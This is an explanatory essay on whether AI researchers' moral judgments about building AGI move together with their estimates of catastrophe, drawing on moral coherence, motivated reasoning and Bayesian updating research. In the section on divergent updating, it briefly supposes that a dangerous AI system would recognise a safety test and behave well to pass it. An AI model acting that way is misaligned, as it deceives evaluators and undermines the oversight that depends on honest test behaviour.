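# Do AI researchers' moral views and risk estimates move together?

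## What does it mean for moral views and risk estimates to move together?

People who think an act is wrong in itself also tend to believe that it does harm and achieves little, and those who think it is right tend to believe that it works. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, report this pattern for capital punishment, stem cell research, same-sex marriage and several other controversies, and argue that the moral judgment partly produces the factual belief. AI researchers have moral views on whether anyone ought to build very powerful AI, and they estimate how likely it is to end in disaster. Whether the views and the estimates move together, and why they would, is an open question. No published study appears to have tested it on AI researchers directly, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on other people and surveys done for other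 purposes.

Imagine two AI researchers, Ruth and Daniel, who have read the same papers and seen the same test results. Ruth thinks building artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work) is wrong in itself, and she puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%. Daniel thinks building it is admirable, and he puts the chance at 1%. Most people wouldn't find either of them strange.

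It is a little strange, though. Ruth's moral view is about what kind of act building AGI is. Her 30% is about what will happen afterwards, which depends on things like how well engineers can control the system. Reading a friend's diary is wrong even if the friend never finds out and nothing comes of it, and swimming out to save a drowning stranger is a fine thing to do and quite likely to kill the swimmer. So there are four possible combinations, and a reasonable person could hold any of them:

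| | Catastrophe is likely | Catastrophe is unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| **Building AGI is wrong in itself** | Nobody may impose so large a change on people who never agreed to it, and it will probably go badly too. | The machines will do as people tell them, but making beings that may have feelings, in order to own and use them, is wrong. |
| **Building AGI is right in itself** | Creating a new kind of intelligence is among the finest things people could do, and it could well kill everyone. | Creating a new kind of intelligence is a fine thing to do, and ordinary engineering will keep it under control. |

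The "wrong but safe" position rests on a common premise. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, and 57% agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may be moral patients, meaning beings whose own welfare people should care about. Someone who believes that could object to manufacturing such beings for use, even if they behaved well. Few of Field's respondents seem to have taken the argument that far, since agreement with the statement had almost no relation to how soon they wanted AGI. The "right but dangerous" position is also coherent. A researcher who holds it might want to wait fifty years, since someone can think an act is good in itself without wanting to do it whatever the risk.

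Ruth is in the top left cell and Daniel is in the bottom right, but two people are too few to show a pattern. Suppose 100 researchers split evenly on the moral question and evenly on the risk. If their answers to the two questions were unrelated, about 25 people would be in each cell. If instead 40 were in Ruth's cell, 40 in Daniel's and 10 in each of the others, that would need an explanation.

The usual measure of this is the correlation coefficient, *r*. It is +1 when two quantities rise together along a straight line, −1 when one falls along a straight line as the other rises, and 0 when there is no straight-line relation between them. It doesn't show which quantity affects the other, or whether something else affects both. For the made-up crowd above, *r* is 0.6, yet a fifth of the researchers hold one of the mixed positions.

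### What is moving with what

A *moral evaluation* is a judgment of how right or wrong an act is. It can be inherent or all-things-considered. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, use "inherent morality" for the morality of an act independent of its consequences. An all-things-considered evaluation also takes the consequences into account.

Philosophers make a related distinction between deontological reasoning, which judges an act by its nature or by a duty, and consequentialist reasoning, which judges it by its results. *What is right is right* (Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, 2018) illustrates this with capital punishment. A deontological opponent thinks the death penalty is wrong because killing a human being is wrong. If an opponent is instead a consequentialist, they think its bad results outweigh its good ones, and they would have to change sides if the reverse were true.

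An all-things-considered evaluation should follow the risk estimate. If Daniel came to believe that AGI had a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, he would presumably stop calling it a good idea to build AGI soon, and this change would need no psychological explanation. Survey questions often fail to separate this kind of evaluation from an inherent one. Field asked respondents when we should build AGI, with options from "never" to "as fast as possible", and a person can answer "never" out of principle, fear, or both. A link between risk estimates and inherent evaluations is the most puzzling, although it can also have innocent explanations, such as a shared source of information behind both answers.

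A *factual risk belief* is an estimate of how likely or how large a harm is. Evidence could in principle show that the estimate is wrong, although decisive evidence about human extinction would come too late to be of much use.

*The fit* is the observed correlation between moral evaluations and factual beliefs, whatever causes it. *Motivated Political Reasoning*, by Barron, Becker and Huck, uses the term "belief-value constellations" for much the same idea. *Moral coherence*, one proposed cause, is a psychological process in which people adjust their factual beliefs to agree with their moral evaluations. A questionnaire is enough to measure the fit, but showing that moral coherence produced it takes an experiment or something close to one.

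### From cognitive dissonance to moral coherence

The idea that people bend some beliefs to suit others goes back at least to the social psychologist Leon Festinger. In 1957 he proposed that a clash between two beliefs, which he called cognitive dissonance, is uncomfortable, and that the discomfort pushes people to get rid of the clash. A smoker who learns that smoking is harmful can quit, or he can look for articles that criticize the research, which may be much easier.

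Festinger defined two beliefs as dissonant when the opposite of one follows from the other. On a strict reading, this doesn't cover an AI researcher who believes both "building AGI is wrong" and "building AGI will turn out fine", because the two don't contradict each other, as the table shows. Moral coherence depends on a wider notion of dissonance that psychologists developed later. As Liu and colleagues recount, researchers came to think that people also prefer beliefs that agree in *feeling*, so a bad act with good results is uncomfortable to contemplate even though there is nothing illogical about it.

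By the 1970s, critics were challenging this whole approach. They pointed out that every experiment supposed to show people believing what they wanted to believe could also be explained by people drawing the conclusion that seemed most plausible given what they already thought. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, responded by proposing a mechanism. *Motivated reasoning* is reasoning in which the wish to reach a conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence. For example, someone who wants to believe that she will do well at university searches her memory and recalls more successes than failures. She then reasons sensibly from this biased sample without realising that it is biased.

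Kunda also argued that people can't believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. When they can't construct one, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. She distinguished directional goals (wanting a particular answer) from accuracy goals (wanting the right answer, whatever it is), and reviewed many experiments in which accuracy goals made people think more carefully and reduced their biases.

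In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) applied the argument to morality, proposing that moral judgments mostly come from quick intuitions and that people find reasons to support them afterwards. In 1991, Turiel and two colleagues had found that people who thought life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, and interpreted the belief as the basis for the judgment. Haidt replied that a correlation can't establish this, because a gut feeling that abortion is bad might just as well cause the belief about when life begins. His reply also applies to Ruth's belief that AGI would escape human control.

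Haidt's own evidence is mixed, however. He and two colleagues had told people about acts that were offensive but harmless, such as a family eating its dead pet dog. Most participants said that nobody was hurt, but they usually condemned the act anyway. How much the act would bother them predicted their verdict better than their claims about harm did, which supports the view that intuition drives moral judgment. But these participants were also content to call an act wrong but harmless, a combination that moral coherence is supposed to make uncomfortable. The stories left no room for a plausible harm, so perhaps nobody could invent one, but predictions about AGI leave plenty of room.

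Peter Ditto and Brittany Liu then applied the idea to beliefs about an act's good and bad consequences. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing several people is to push a large man into its path. Liu and colleagues expect people to avoid choosing between the principle and the better result, whereas psychologists had mostly assumed that people make that choice and live with its downside. The gut reaction against pushing is hard to change, so people change their beliefs about the consequences instead. Someone who recoils from pushing the man may begin to doubt that one body could stop a trolley, and may dwell on how much he would suffer, until the act that felt wrong also seems useless. Liu and Ditto call this "motivated consequentialism".

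Liu and Ditto's real-life example is Nebraska's repeal of the death penalty in 2015. Supporters of repeal said that executions were immoral and did not deter crime. The governor, Pete Ricketts, said that executions were consistent with Catholic teaching and public safety. Hardly anyone in these debates seems to say that the death penalty is wrong but saves lives, or that it is just but useless. We can't tell from the debate alone which belief came first, so Liu and Ditto rely on an experiment in which purely moral essays changed readers' beliefs about whether the death penalty works.

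In Liu and colleagues' account, influence runs from facts to morals as well as from morals to facts. Beliefs and feelings adjust to one another until they settle, and people judge an act more or less harshly depending on how it happened to turn out. Liu and colleagues concede that few studies have directly tested their specific predictions.

A rival explanation doesn't require people to want any particular conclusion. Across real activities, risk and benefit tend to go together, if only because societies forbid things that are both dangerous and useless. Yet the more useful a technology seems to people, the safer it seems. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, attribute this to an *affect heuristic*: people have one overall good or bad feeling about, say, pesticides, and judge both the risk and the benefit from it.

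If that is right, people in a hurry should do it more. Finucane and colleagues had 54 psychology students rate the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies. Some students had about five seconds per item and others had no time limit. Excluding two extreme items (cigarettes and solar power), each student's risk and benefit ratings correlated at −0.45 on average under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The negative relation itself seems more robust. Of the 26 students without a time limit, 22 showed it, and a later replication, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, found it again across three technologies. An AI researcher who has thought about catastrophe for ten years has had far more time than these students, which is some reason to expect a weaker effect, but having time clearly doesn't eliminate it. The students also rated benefits,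 not right and wrong, so extending the result to moral evaluations is an inference.

Ruth would give the same questionnaire answers whichever of these processes produced her 30%. She may want AGI to be dangerous because she has said publicly for years that it is, which would be motivated reasoning. She may feel dread when she thinks about AGI and infer a high probability from that feeling, which would be the affect heuristic. Her conviction that building it is wrong may have raised her estimate, which would be moral coherence. Liu and colleagues treat that as a form of motivated reasoning, broadly defined. Or she may have reached 30% by examining the evidence carefully.

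### Why AI researchers are an important case

AI researchers disagree about risk to a degree hard to match in other technical fields. Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who considers it effectively zero. Ordinary reasoning can lead people to estimates that far apart if they disagree about, for instance, whether advanced AI would have drives of its own, so the gap is not evidence that moral feeling shaped either man's number.

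Most researchers fall in between. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its large 2023 survey of AI researchers reports a median estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction or something like it, and 10% for one version of the question. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* say the wording of such questions inflates the answers.

Researchers' risk estimates may differ partly because they define the risk differently. They call their estimate "p(doom)", and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) notes that some people use the term to mean literal extinction while others include lesser disasters. Someone who counts the collapse of civilization should give a higher number than someone who counts only extinction, even if they agree about everything else. If people who disapprove of AGI also tend to use the broader definition, that alone would make moral views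 and risk estimates correlate.

The estimates matter outside AI research. In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a statement asking governments and others to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A safety rule that halved the chance of catastrophe would remove 15 percentage points of risk if Ruth is right, but only half a point if Daniel is right. If the reduction is only half a point, a government might reasonably decide that the rule costs too much. Field worries that unwarranted skepticism could be catastrophic and that undue alarm could mean missed opportunities.

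Researchers also have a personal stake in the answer, which can give them directional goals, meaning a wish to reach a particular conclusion. Few people want to believe that their job may help to kill a great many people. Someone who has built a career on warning about AI risk would find it awkward to learn that there was nothing to warn about.

Kunda's limit on motivated reasoning may be unusually weak here. It requires evidence strong enough to make the preferred conclusion hard to defend, and as Axios says, there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. A clever person can build a respectable argument for 1% or for 30%. But AI researchers often have to defend their estimates to colleagues who disagree, and in several of the experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgments to others showed less bias. The expectation helped only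 when people had it before they saw the evidence, so researchers who settled on a number years ago and have been defending it since may not get the same benefit.

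## What have experiments shown about moral views changing factual beliefs?

A purely moral argument can change what people believe about an act's consequences, at least while they fill in a questionnaire. Liu and Ditto showed this with essays about the death penalty in the last of the three studies in their 2013 paper. The other two studies measured how closely people's moral views and factual beliefs matched, but an experiment was needed to show what caused the match.

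### The footbridge and the website

In the study of artificial dilemmas, Liu and colleagues report that people who thought it was inherently immoral to push the large man off the footbridge gave him a lower chance of stopping the trolley, and expected him to suffer more pain, than people who thought it was acceptable.

This odd example is useful because participants probably didn't pick up their moral view and their factual belief from the same source, as they easily could have with capital punishment. Newspapers don't cover whether a large man's body can stop a vehicle, and no political party has a position on it.

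Even so, the factual belief may have come first. *Decisions in moral dilemmas* points out that a consequentialist can also refuse to push if they doubt that it would work. Suppose there are five people on the track and the man's body would stop the trolley with probability *p*. Pushing him kills one person for certain and saves 5*p* people on average, so it is worth doing only if *p* is above 20%. Someone who puts *p* at 10% should not push, even if they have no objection to killing one person to save five.

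The difference in expected pain is harder to explain this way, since hardly anyone would let five people die to spare one man a more painful death. But some participants may have pictured the pain vividly and found the push more immoral as a result.

In their second study, Liu and Ditto asked 1,567 visitors to yourmorals.org, Jonathan Haidt's website, for their views on four real controversies, according to Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’*: capital punishment, the forceful interrogation of suspected terrorists, embryonic stem cell research, and the promotion of condoms in sex education. Conservatives generally accept the first two, and liberals generally accept the last two. So if a pattern held for all four, it couldn't come from just one side being badly informed.

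Participants rated from one to seven how morally wrong each practice was and whether it would be wrong even if it achieved its aims. Then they answered questions about its likely costs and benefits, such as how well the death penalty deters crime and how likely wrongful convictions are. On all four issues, the more inherently immoral people thought a practice was, the fewer benefits and the more costs they expected. For example, people who thought condom education was wrong even if it prevented pregnancy and disease were also less likely to believe that condoms prevent them, though how well condoms work doesn't depend on whether schools should recommend them.

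Ringel and colleagues describe these correlations as moderate to strong. Liu and colleagues have also found the pattern for global warming, marijuana, vegetarianism and casual sex. They say participants seldom saw any of the original four issues as a dilemma.

Liu and Ditto used the words "even if" to address the obvious explanation that people call the death penalty wrong *because* they think it doesn't work. A strict consequentialist shouldn't agree that an effective policy is wrong. But participants had to imagine only that the policy has its benefits, not that it has no costs. Someone who believes that courts often send innocent people to their deaths could consistently judge, based on results alone, that capital punishment is wrong even if it prevents crime. That could explain the correlation with beliefs about costs. It is less able to explain the correlation with beliefs about benefits,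 although some people may have ignored the hypothetical and reported how they felt about the death penalty.

Another problem is that a person's moral and factual beliefs can match because they came from the same sources, even if neither influenced the other. For example, a man whose church, friends and newspaper all oppose stem cell research will probably hear from them that it is wrong and that it doesn't cure anybody.

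Moral views and factual beliefs matched more closely among people with strong moral convictions, people who thought they knew a lot about the topic, and conservatives. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, a commentary on the paper, quotes Liu and Ditto's caution that the political difference was modest and that liberals showed the same pattern. Visitors to a website about morality may have firmer moral views than most people. In that respect, they might be closer than a representative sample to AI researchers who have thought hard about the ethics of AGI.

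### The essays

In the third study, participants answered moral and factual questions about capital punishment, read one of two essays, and answered the questions again. One essay argued that capital punishment is inherently moral, and the other that it is inherently immoral. Both used only deontological arguments and did not mention deterrence, wrongful executions, or any other good or bad consequence.

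The essays changed people's moral views in the expected directions, and also changed their factual beliefs. Those who read the essay against the death penalty moved towards believing that the state was likely to execute innocent people and that executions were unlikely to prevent crime. Those who read the essay in favour moved towards believing that the death penalty had more benefits and fewer drawbacks.

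The survey couldn't have shown that moral views change factual beliefs. A woman who says that executions don't deter anyone may have decided they are wrong for that very reason, or she may have got both ideas from her newspaper. In the experiment, her newspaper didn't affect which essay she read, and the essay gave her no facts about deterrence from which to draw a moral conclusion. If her belief about deterrence still changes, and people who read the opposite essay change in the opposite direction, then the moral argument had some effect on that belief.

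It is less clear how the essay had that effect. Liu and Ditto attribute it to moral coherence. In their account, the essay made the death penalty seem more wrong, which made its supposed benefits uncomfortable to believe in. But the affect heuristic predicts the same result. If people judge drawbacks and benefits from one overall feeling, as the students in Finucane's study seemed to do with technologies, then anything that makes the death penalty feel worse should also make it seem less useful. A film about how squalid execution chambers are might work as well as a moral argument.

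Some readers may also have treated the essay as evidence. Someone who finds the moral case against executions better than they had realised might suspect that the practical case is better too, which is a weak but not unreasonable inference.

Alternatively, participants may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Answering the same questions before and after reading a persuasive essay gave them a fairly strong hint. Guessing would produce movement in both directions because the two groups read different essays.

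Even if moral coherence is the right explanation, the experiment shows only that moral views can change factual beliefs, not how often they do. The correlations among the website's visitors had years to develop, and we can't tell from the essays how much of the correlation came from moral views, facts, or newspapers.

The essay experiment doesn't seem to have a published replication, so any conclusion depends heavily on one study of one issue. Most people have opinions on that issue, but few have researched it. An AI researcher who has spent years arguing about whether AGI would escape human control presumably has more beliefs supporting her estimate of that risk, so one essay might not change it.

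### Reminding people of their values

In a milder experiment, Barron and colleagues had people think about the moral views they already held, rather than changing those views, and tested whether this changed their factual beliefs.

The researchers ran the experiment online in January 2020 with a nationally representative sample of 1,863 Americans. One group of 385 people rated their agreement with six moral statements, such as "It is wrong to eat animals", and then judged how likely six related factual statements were to be true, such as "Animals feel less pain than humans". The other five topics were migration, gender equality, abortion, prostitution and same-sex marriage. Another group of 375 judged only the factual statements. The researchers chose factual questions on which scientists have no clear consensus, because people seem more willing to distort a belief when they don't expect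 to find out it was wrong. Scientists also have no clear consensus on the risk from AGI.

Moral and factual answers were correlated, as in Liu and Ditto's survey. But the reminder seemed to have no overall effect, and the two groups' factual answers had almost identical distributions. Barron and colleagues had predicted an overall effect, and a larger one on the topics that divided people most on values, but the effect was no larger on those topics than on the others.

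The effect appeared when comparing participants by politics. Each factual answer received a score from one to five, with higher scores for answers that support the usual position on the left. Among participants who hadn't rated the moral statements, people on the left scored 0.27 points higher than people on the right. Among those who had rated them, the gap was 0.47. Compared with the group that hadn't rated the statements, people on the right scored about 0.12 lower and people on the left about 0.08 higher, so the two differences largely cancelled out in the overall figures.

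This result held up when the researchers grouped people by party or by their 2016 vote instead. They had predicted a wider gap before collecting the data, but hadn't specified the exact calculation they used to test for it. Their other two predictions about the reminder failed, so the success of this one deserves only moderate weight.

The result is also about political camps, which are not quite the same as moral views. The people who skipped the moral statements never said what their values were, so the researchers had to compare left with right. For a conservative who believes in open borders, thinking about the issue might push her towards the belief that migration benefits every country, which suits her own values, or towards whatever most conservatives believe. The experiment can't distinguish the two, and Barron and colleagues themselves suspect that people were conforming to their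 group. The same could happen among AI researchers. A question about the ethics of AGI might remind Daniel which colleagues he usually sides with, and he might then give a risk estimate closer to theirs.

Barron and colleagues also tested whether money would change people's beliefs. For each topic, participants could split $3 between themselves and a related charity. A group of 377 knew this while they were answering, which gave them a reason to decide that the charity's cause was weak, but it made no difference to their answers on average. Another 363 knew that a stranger would see their answers and then decide how much to give, and they didn't exaggerate either. The researchers conclude that deep values are a stronger motive than money. That may be true, but only one of the six decisions counted, so participants could gain at most $3, and an AI researcher's salary is a much larger inducement.

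Thinking about values had no substantial effect on how much people donated. So the change in belief may have been shallow, or people may not consult their factual beliefs much when they donate.

### Deciding about a coal mine

*A coherence-based approach to moral trade-offs* (Runagall-McNaull, Kashima and Laham, 2024) measured people's beliefs before and after they worked through a single moral decision. The researchers asked 251 people in the UK to imagine leading a developing country and choosing whether to approve a coal mine. Two advisers, one for the mine and one against, made seven claims each. They disagreed about facts, such as whether the mine would create many jobs or very few, and about priorities, such as whether the government should care most about human welfare or the environment.

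Participants had already rated the 14 claims, mixed in with 16 irrelevant ones so that they wouldn't see the connection. After deciding, they rated the 14 again. Those who approved the mine now agreed more with the claims in its favour, and those who rejected it agreed with them less, although the two groups had started with fairly similar views.

People might have been justifying a choice they had already announced, so the researchers ran a second study with 600 students at the University of Melbourne, in four groups of 150. One group repeated the original task. Another read the dilemma but rated the claims again before anyone asked them for a decision. Their beliefs diverged in the same way, so justifying an announced choice can't be the whole explanation.

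The remaining groups didn't diverge. One had read about a similar country with the same coal and problems, but no choice between welfare and the environment. The other had read a history of pasta. The researchers had expected any careful reading of the material to cause divergence, but it didn't. Divergence seems to require a conflict between two things people care about, as we would expect from moral coherence.

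There are two reasons for caution. The researchers averaged the factual claims together with the claims about priorities, so people may have changed their minds mostly about what matters, and hardly at all about facts such as the number of jobs. Participants also chose for themselves whether to approve the mine, so someone who found the pro-mine adviser convincing could quite rationally both believe more of her claims and approve it.

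The study also found that the *coherence* and *consistency* of people's beliefs rose during the task. The researchers scored each person's agreement with a claim from −1 to +1. They measured the coherence of two claims on the same side as 1 minus the difference between their scores, so scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.8, while 0.8 and −0.4 give −0.2. Consistency is how strongly a person's beliefs favour the decision that the person made. *Causal coherence*, which covers the two studies together (851 participants), reports that the statistical links between different beliefs also grew stronger.

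In both studies, people were more confident in their decision when their final beliefs were consistent with it. Their confidence seems to have come from this consistency, which they had partly created themselves by changing their beliefs in the previous half hour. Similarly, a University of Chicago dissertation (Cao, 2026) found that moral conviction made people more confident in their factual judgments without making them more accurate. Confidence was an especially poor guide to accuracy when the facts conflicted with a strongly moralized belief. If Ruth and Daniel are both very sure of their numbers, that may not mean either has looked at the evidence more carefully than anyone else.

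### Different readings of the same facts

People can agree about what happened and still disagree about what it shows. In a 2015 experiment by Ames and Lee, which Liu and colleagues describe, participants read about interrogators who foiled a terrorist plot using information, some of which came from coercion. Participants who found harsh interrogation morally acceptable thought the coerced information was more valuable than the rest.

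Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that moral intuitions shape how people interpret facts. The evidence is weaker than that from the essays, because participants already held their moral views before the study. Someone who had heard that harsh interrogation produces good intelligence might have accepted the practice for that reason, and then interpreted the story to fit what they had heard.

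An older study by Alicke (1992), also described by Liu and colleagues, did control the moral side by varying why a young man was rushing home when he had a traffic accident. He wanted to hide either cocaine from his parents or their anniversary present. People saw him as more of a cause of the accident when he was hiding cocaine, although it is hard to see how the cocaine could have affected the traffic. The study is limited by its use of the word "cause", which in ordinary speech is close to "blame". The number of murders that the death penalty prevents is much more clearly a factual matter.

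Perhaps the most relevant of these studies to AI is about video games. Ringel and colleagues describe an experiment by Rothmund and others (2015) in which people read a news story that threatened their values. Afterwards, those who cared a lot about nonviolence were more willing to believe scientists and politicians who claimed that violent games have harmful effects. A related study found that people think more highly of research that supports their attitude when they feel that an important value is threatened.

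These people only had to be a little less demanding of somebody else's argument for a danger. AI researchers seem more likely to do the same than to make up reasons from nothing, since new arguments about AI risk appear all the time and nobody can check all of them thoroughly. The Cultural Cognition Project's commentary argues that cost-benefit reasoning is generally easy to skew because it often depends on disputed evidence.

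### From facts to morals, and from volunteers to researchers

Experiments also provide evidence that factual beliefs can change moral views. In one study in *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, about 550 people read either that sleep aids harm other people or that they help. The researchers then asked, among other things, how much participants' feelings about sleep aids were connected to their beliefs about right and wrong. As the title indicates, people moralize a health behaviour when they think it does harm.

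If a survey found that AI researchers who consider AGI wrong also give higher risk estimates, both explanations would have experimental support. Both could be true of the same person. Ruth might have read an argument that AGI was likely to kill everyone, and come to think that building it was wicked. If the argument later turned out to be flawed, her moral view might survive and help to keep her estimate at 30%. None of these experiments followed people for long enough to see whether that happens.

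The participants were also mostly members of the public and students. Probably few of them had a professional reputation that depended on their answers, and many may have seen nothing wrong with letting morality influence their beliefs. In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things that the evidence didn't support, across a range of everyday situations. Colleagues would probably find it odd if an AI researcher justified a 30% risk estimate by saying that building AI is wrong. That might make researchers less prone to this kind of reasoning, or just better at finding other reasons to give.

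The experiments were also short, so they may understate or overstate how much a moral view changes factual beliefs over years. Barron and colleagues point out that theirs left out slower processes, such as a biased search for information and selective memory. A researcher who finds AGI repugnant has had years to choose what to read and whom to talk to, which could have a much larger effect than a single essay. But she has probably also come across a lot of good evidence she wasn't looking for.

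## When is the fit a bias, and when is it sound reasoning?

A fit between AI researchers' moral views and their risk estimates wouldn't by itself show that anyone was biased. There are at least four explanations for it, and Ruth, with her 30%, could be an example of any of them:

- *Facts drive morals.* Ruth looked at the evidence, arrived at 30%, and concluded that nobody should take such a risk.
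- *Morals drive facts.* Ruth found the project repugnant, and her estimate rose to match.
- *Something else drives both.* Ruth picked up her moral view and her estimate from the same friends, or she is a gloomy person who expects the worst of people and machines alike.
- *The questionnaire creates the fit.* Ruth's moral view has nothing to do with her estimate, but the survey's questions made them look related.

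Moral coherence predicts that people's moral views shape their factual beliefs, which most people would call a bias. If Ruth instead based her moral views on her factual beliefs, she has reasoned well. All four explanations could apply in the same survey, so the practical problem is to find out how much each contributes.

### When facts drive morals

Suppose two researchers judge AGI purely by its results, and both count the benefit of building it as 1 and the harm of a catastrophe as 20. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the expected harm is 20*p*, which exceeds the benefit when *p* is above 5%. (If a catastrophe would also wipe out the benefit, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%.) The one who puts *p* at 2% expects a harm of 0.4 and approves of building AGI, while the one who puts it at 10% expects a harm of 2 and objects. They have the same values and neither has made a mistake,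 but a survey would record a moral disagreement that matches their factual one perfectly.

Among real researchers, the match between risk estimates and moral views would be looser, because people also disagree about the stakes. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be 200 times as bad as the benefit is good objects to any risk above 0.5%, while someone who thinks it would be 5 times as bad accepts risks up to 20%. So a researcher who puts the risk at 2% might object while one who puts it at 10% approves. Sound reasoning can therefore produce a moderate correlation with many exceptions, which is roughly what moral coherence would also produce.

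In a 2022 draft of their paper, Barron and colleagues described the rational model, in which values may depend on beliefs but beliefs shouldn't depend on values. Someone who learns that animals feel pain much as humans do may reasonably come to oppose eating them, but opposing it is no reason to think that animals feel pain. Barron and colleagues add that forming a moral view from such a fact doesn't break David Hume's rule against deriving an "ought" from facts alone, because the person also relies on the moral premise that suffering is something to avoid.

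All this applies most easily to all-things-considered evaluations, but an inherent evaluation can also depend on risk. Drunk driving is wrong because of the risk, even when the driver gets home without hitting anyone. Somebody could similarly object to AGI because it is wrong to risk the lives of people who never agreed to it, even if nobody is harmed. This objection is deontological, but it still depends on the probability, since few people would make it about a one-in-a-billion chance.

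This complicates surveys, including any that borrow Liu and Ditto's "even if" wording, because a researcher who answers that building AGI would be wrong even if it turned out well might still be relying on a risk estimate.

### Shared causes and misleading questions

A third factor can create a fit between two opinions that have no influence on each other. Suppose 50 researchers belong to a worried community, where 80% think AGI is wrong and 80% think catastrophe is likely. Another 50 belong to a hopeful community, where 20% hold each view. Within each community the two opinions are unrelated, so a researcher in the worried community who thinks AGI is right is as likely to expect catastrophe as one who thinks it is wrong. But across all 100 researchers, 34 hold both views, 34 hold neither, and 32 hold one but not the other, which gives a correlation of 0.36.

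Whether these researchers have reasoned well depends on how their communities formed their opinions. It is sensible to trust well-informed colleagues, but less sensible to repeat what friends think about a subject none of them has studied. Researchers may also have chosen their community because of what they already believed, in which case it influenced their views less than it seems.

Halo answers are one way a questionnaire can create a fit between moral views and risk estimates. A respondent who dislikes AGI ticks the bad end of every scale without thinking much about each question.

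Misreading the question can also make moral views and risk estimates correlate. "Is building AGI wrong in itself?" is an odd question, and many people would probably answer the more familiar question of whether it is wrong all things considered. Suppose that inherent views and risk estimates are unrelated among 100 researchers, but 60 of them misread the question and answer "wrong" if they expect catastrophe and "right" if they don't. The 40 careful readers are spread evenly, with 10 in each of the four combinations. The other 60 add 30 people to "wrong, catastrophe likely" and 30 to "right, catastrophe unlikely", so the survey finds 40 people in each of those combinations and 10 in each of the other two. That is a correlation of 0.6, although the correlation between the researchers' actual inherent views and their risk estimates is zero.

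Question order may matter too. When Barron and colleagues had people rate moral statements first, the left and right differed more in their answers about facts. So putting questions about the ethics of AGI before questions about its risk might partly produce the fit that a survey is meant to measure.

### Why a growing disagreement proves little

Two people can see the same evidence and end up further apart without either of them being biased. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The rule is easiest to use with odds. A person's new odds that a claim is true are their old odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

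Suppose one researcher begins with a 2% chance of catastrophe and another with 20%. Both read about a result that is three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as it is otherwise. The first researcher's estimate rises to 5.8% (odds of 2:98 become 6:98), and the second's rises to 42.9% (20:80 becomes 60:80). The gap between them grows from 18 percentage points to 37, although both updated correctly on the same evidence.

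If independent results of the same strength kept arriving, the gap would keep growing for a while and then shrink:

| Results seen | Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 20% | 18 |
| 1 | 5.8% | 42.9% | 37 |
| 2 | 15.5% | 69.2% | 54 |
| 3 | 35.5% | 87.1% | 52 |
| 4 | 62.3% | 95.3% | 33 |
| 5 | 83.2% | 98.4% | 15 |

The researchers' moral views needn't move in the same way as their risk estimates. If both judge AGI by its consequences and object to it when they put the risk above 5%, they disagree about its ethics at the start, when one estimates 2% and the other 20%. After a single result raises both estimates above 5%, they agree that AGI is objectionable, even though the gap between their estimates has doubled.

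Two sensible people can move their risk estimates in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. Suppose an AI system behaves perfectly in a safety test. One researcher finds the result reassuring because they think a dangerous system would usually slip up. Another finds it slightly worrying because she thinks a dangerous system would recognise the test and behave well, while a safe one would make the occasional clumsy mistake.

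*The Fake News Effect* (2020), an experimental paper on political beliefs, lists three reasons why two people might disagree at a given moment: they started with different beliefs, they got their news from different sources, or they drew distorted inferences from it. Measuring their beliefs at a single point in time isn't enough to tell which of these caused the disagreement.

None of this shows that Ruth's estimate is unbiased, though. Bayes' rule specifies how people should revise their beliefs, but it puts few constraints on the beliefs they start with. If Ruth's distaste for AGI inflated her estimate ten years ago, some of that inflation probably remains, even if she has updated correctly ever since.

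### What the usual experiments confuse

Experiments should give better evidence than snapshot data, but Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two of the most common designs often don't. In *outcome switching*, participants read about a study with fixed methods, and the experimenters randomly vary whether its conclusion suits the participant's politics. In *party cues*, everyone gets the same information, and the experimenters randomly vary whether the source endorsing it is politically congenial to the participant. If participants respond more favourably when the conclusion or source suits them, the experimenters infer that participants were reasoning towards the answer they wanted.

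This inference assumes *excludability*, which here means that the random assignment affects people's answers only by changing what they want to be true. Tappin and colleagues argue that the assignment often changes other things as well. In particular, a conclusion that suits someone's politics is usually one they already considered likely.

A numerical example shows how much this can matter. Daniel is 90% sure that an AI safety technique works, and Ruth is 90% sure that it doesn't. They agree that a study of the technique has an 80% chance of being sound, in which case it gives the right answer, and a 20% chance of being flawed, in which case it has a 50% chance of giving the right answer. A study then reports that the technique failed.

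For Daniel, the probability that the study was sound and gave that report was 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the probability that it was flawed and gave that report was 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. He should now put the chance of a flaw at 0.10/0.18, or 56%. For Ruth the two probabilities are 0.72 and 0.10, so she should put the chance of a flaw at only 12%. An experimenter who asked them to rate the study's quality would get very different ratings of identical methods, just as if each were protecting a favourite conclusion.

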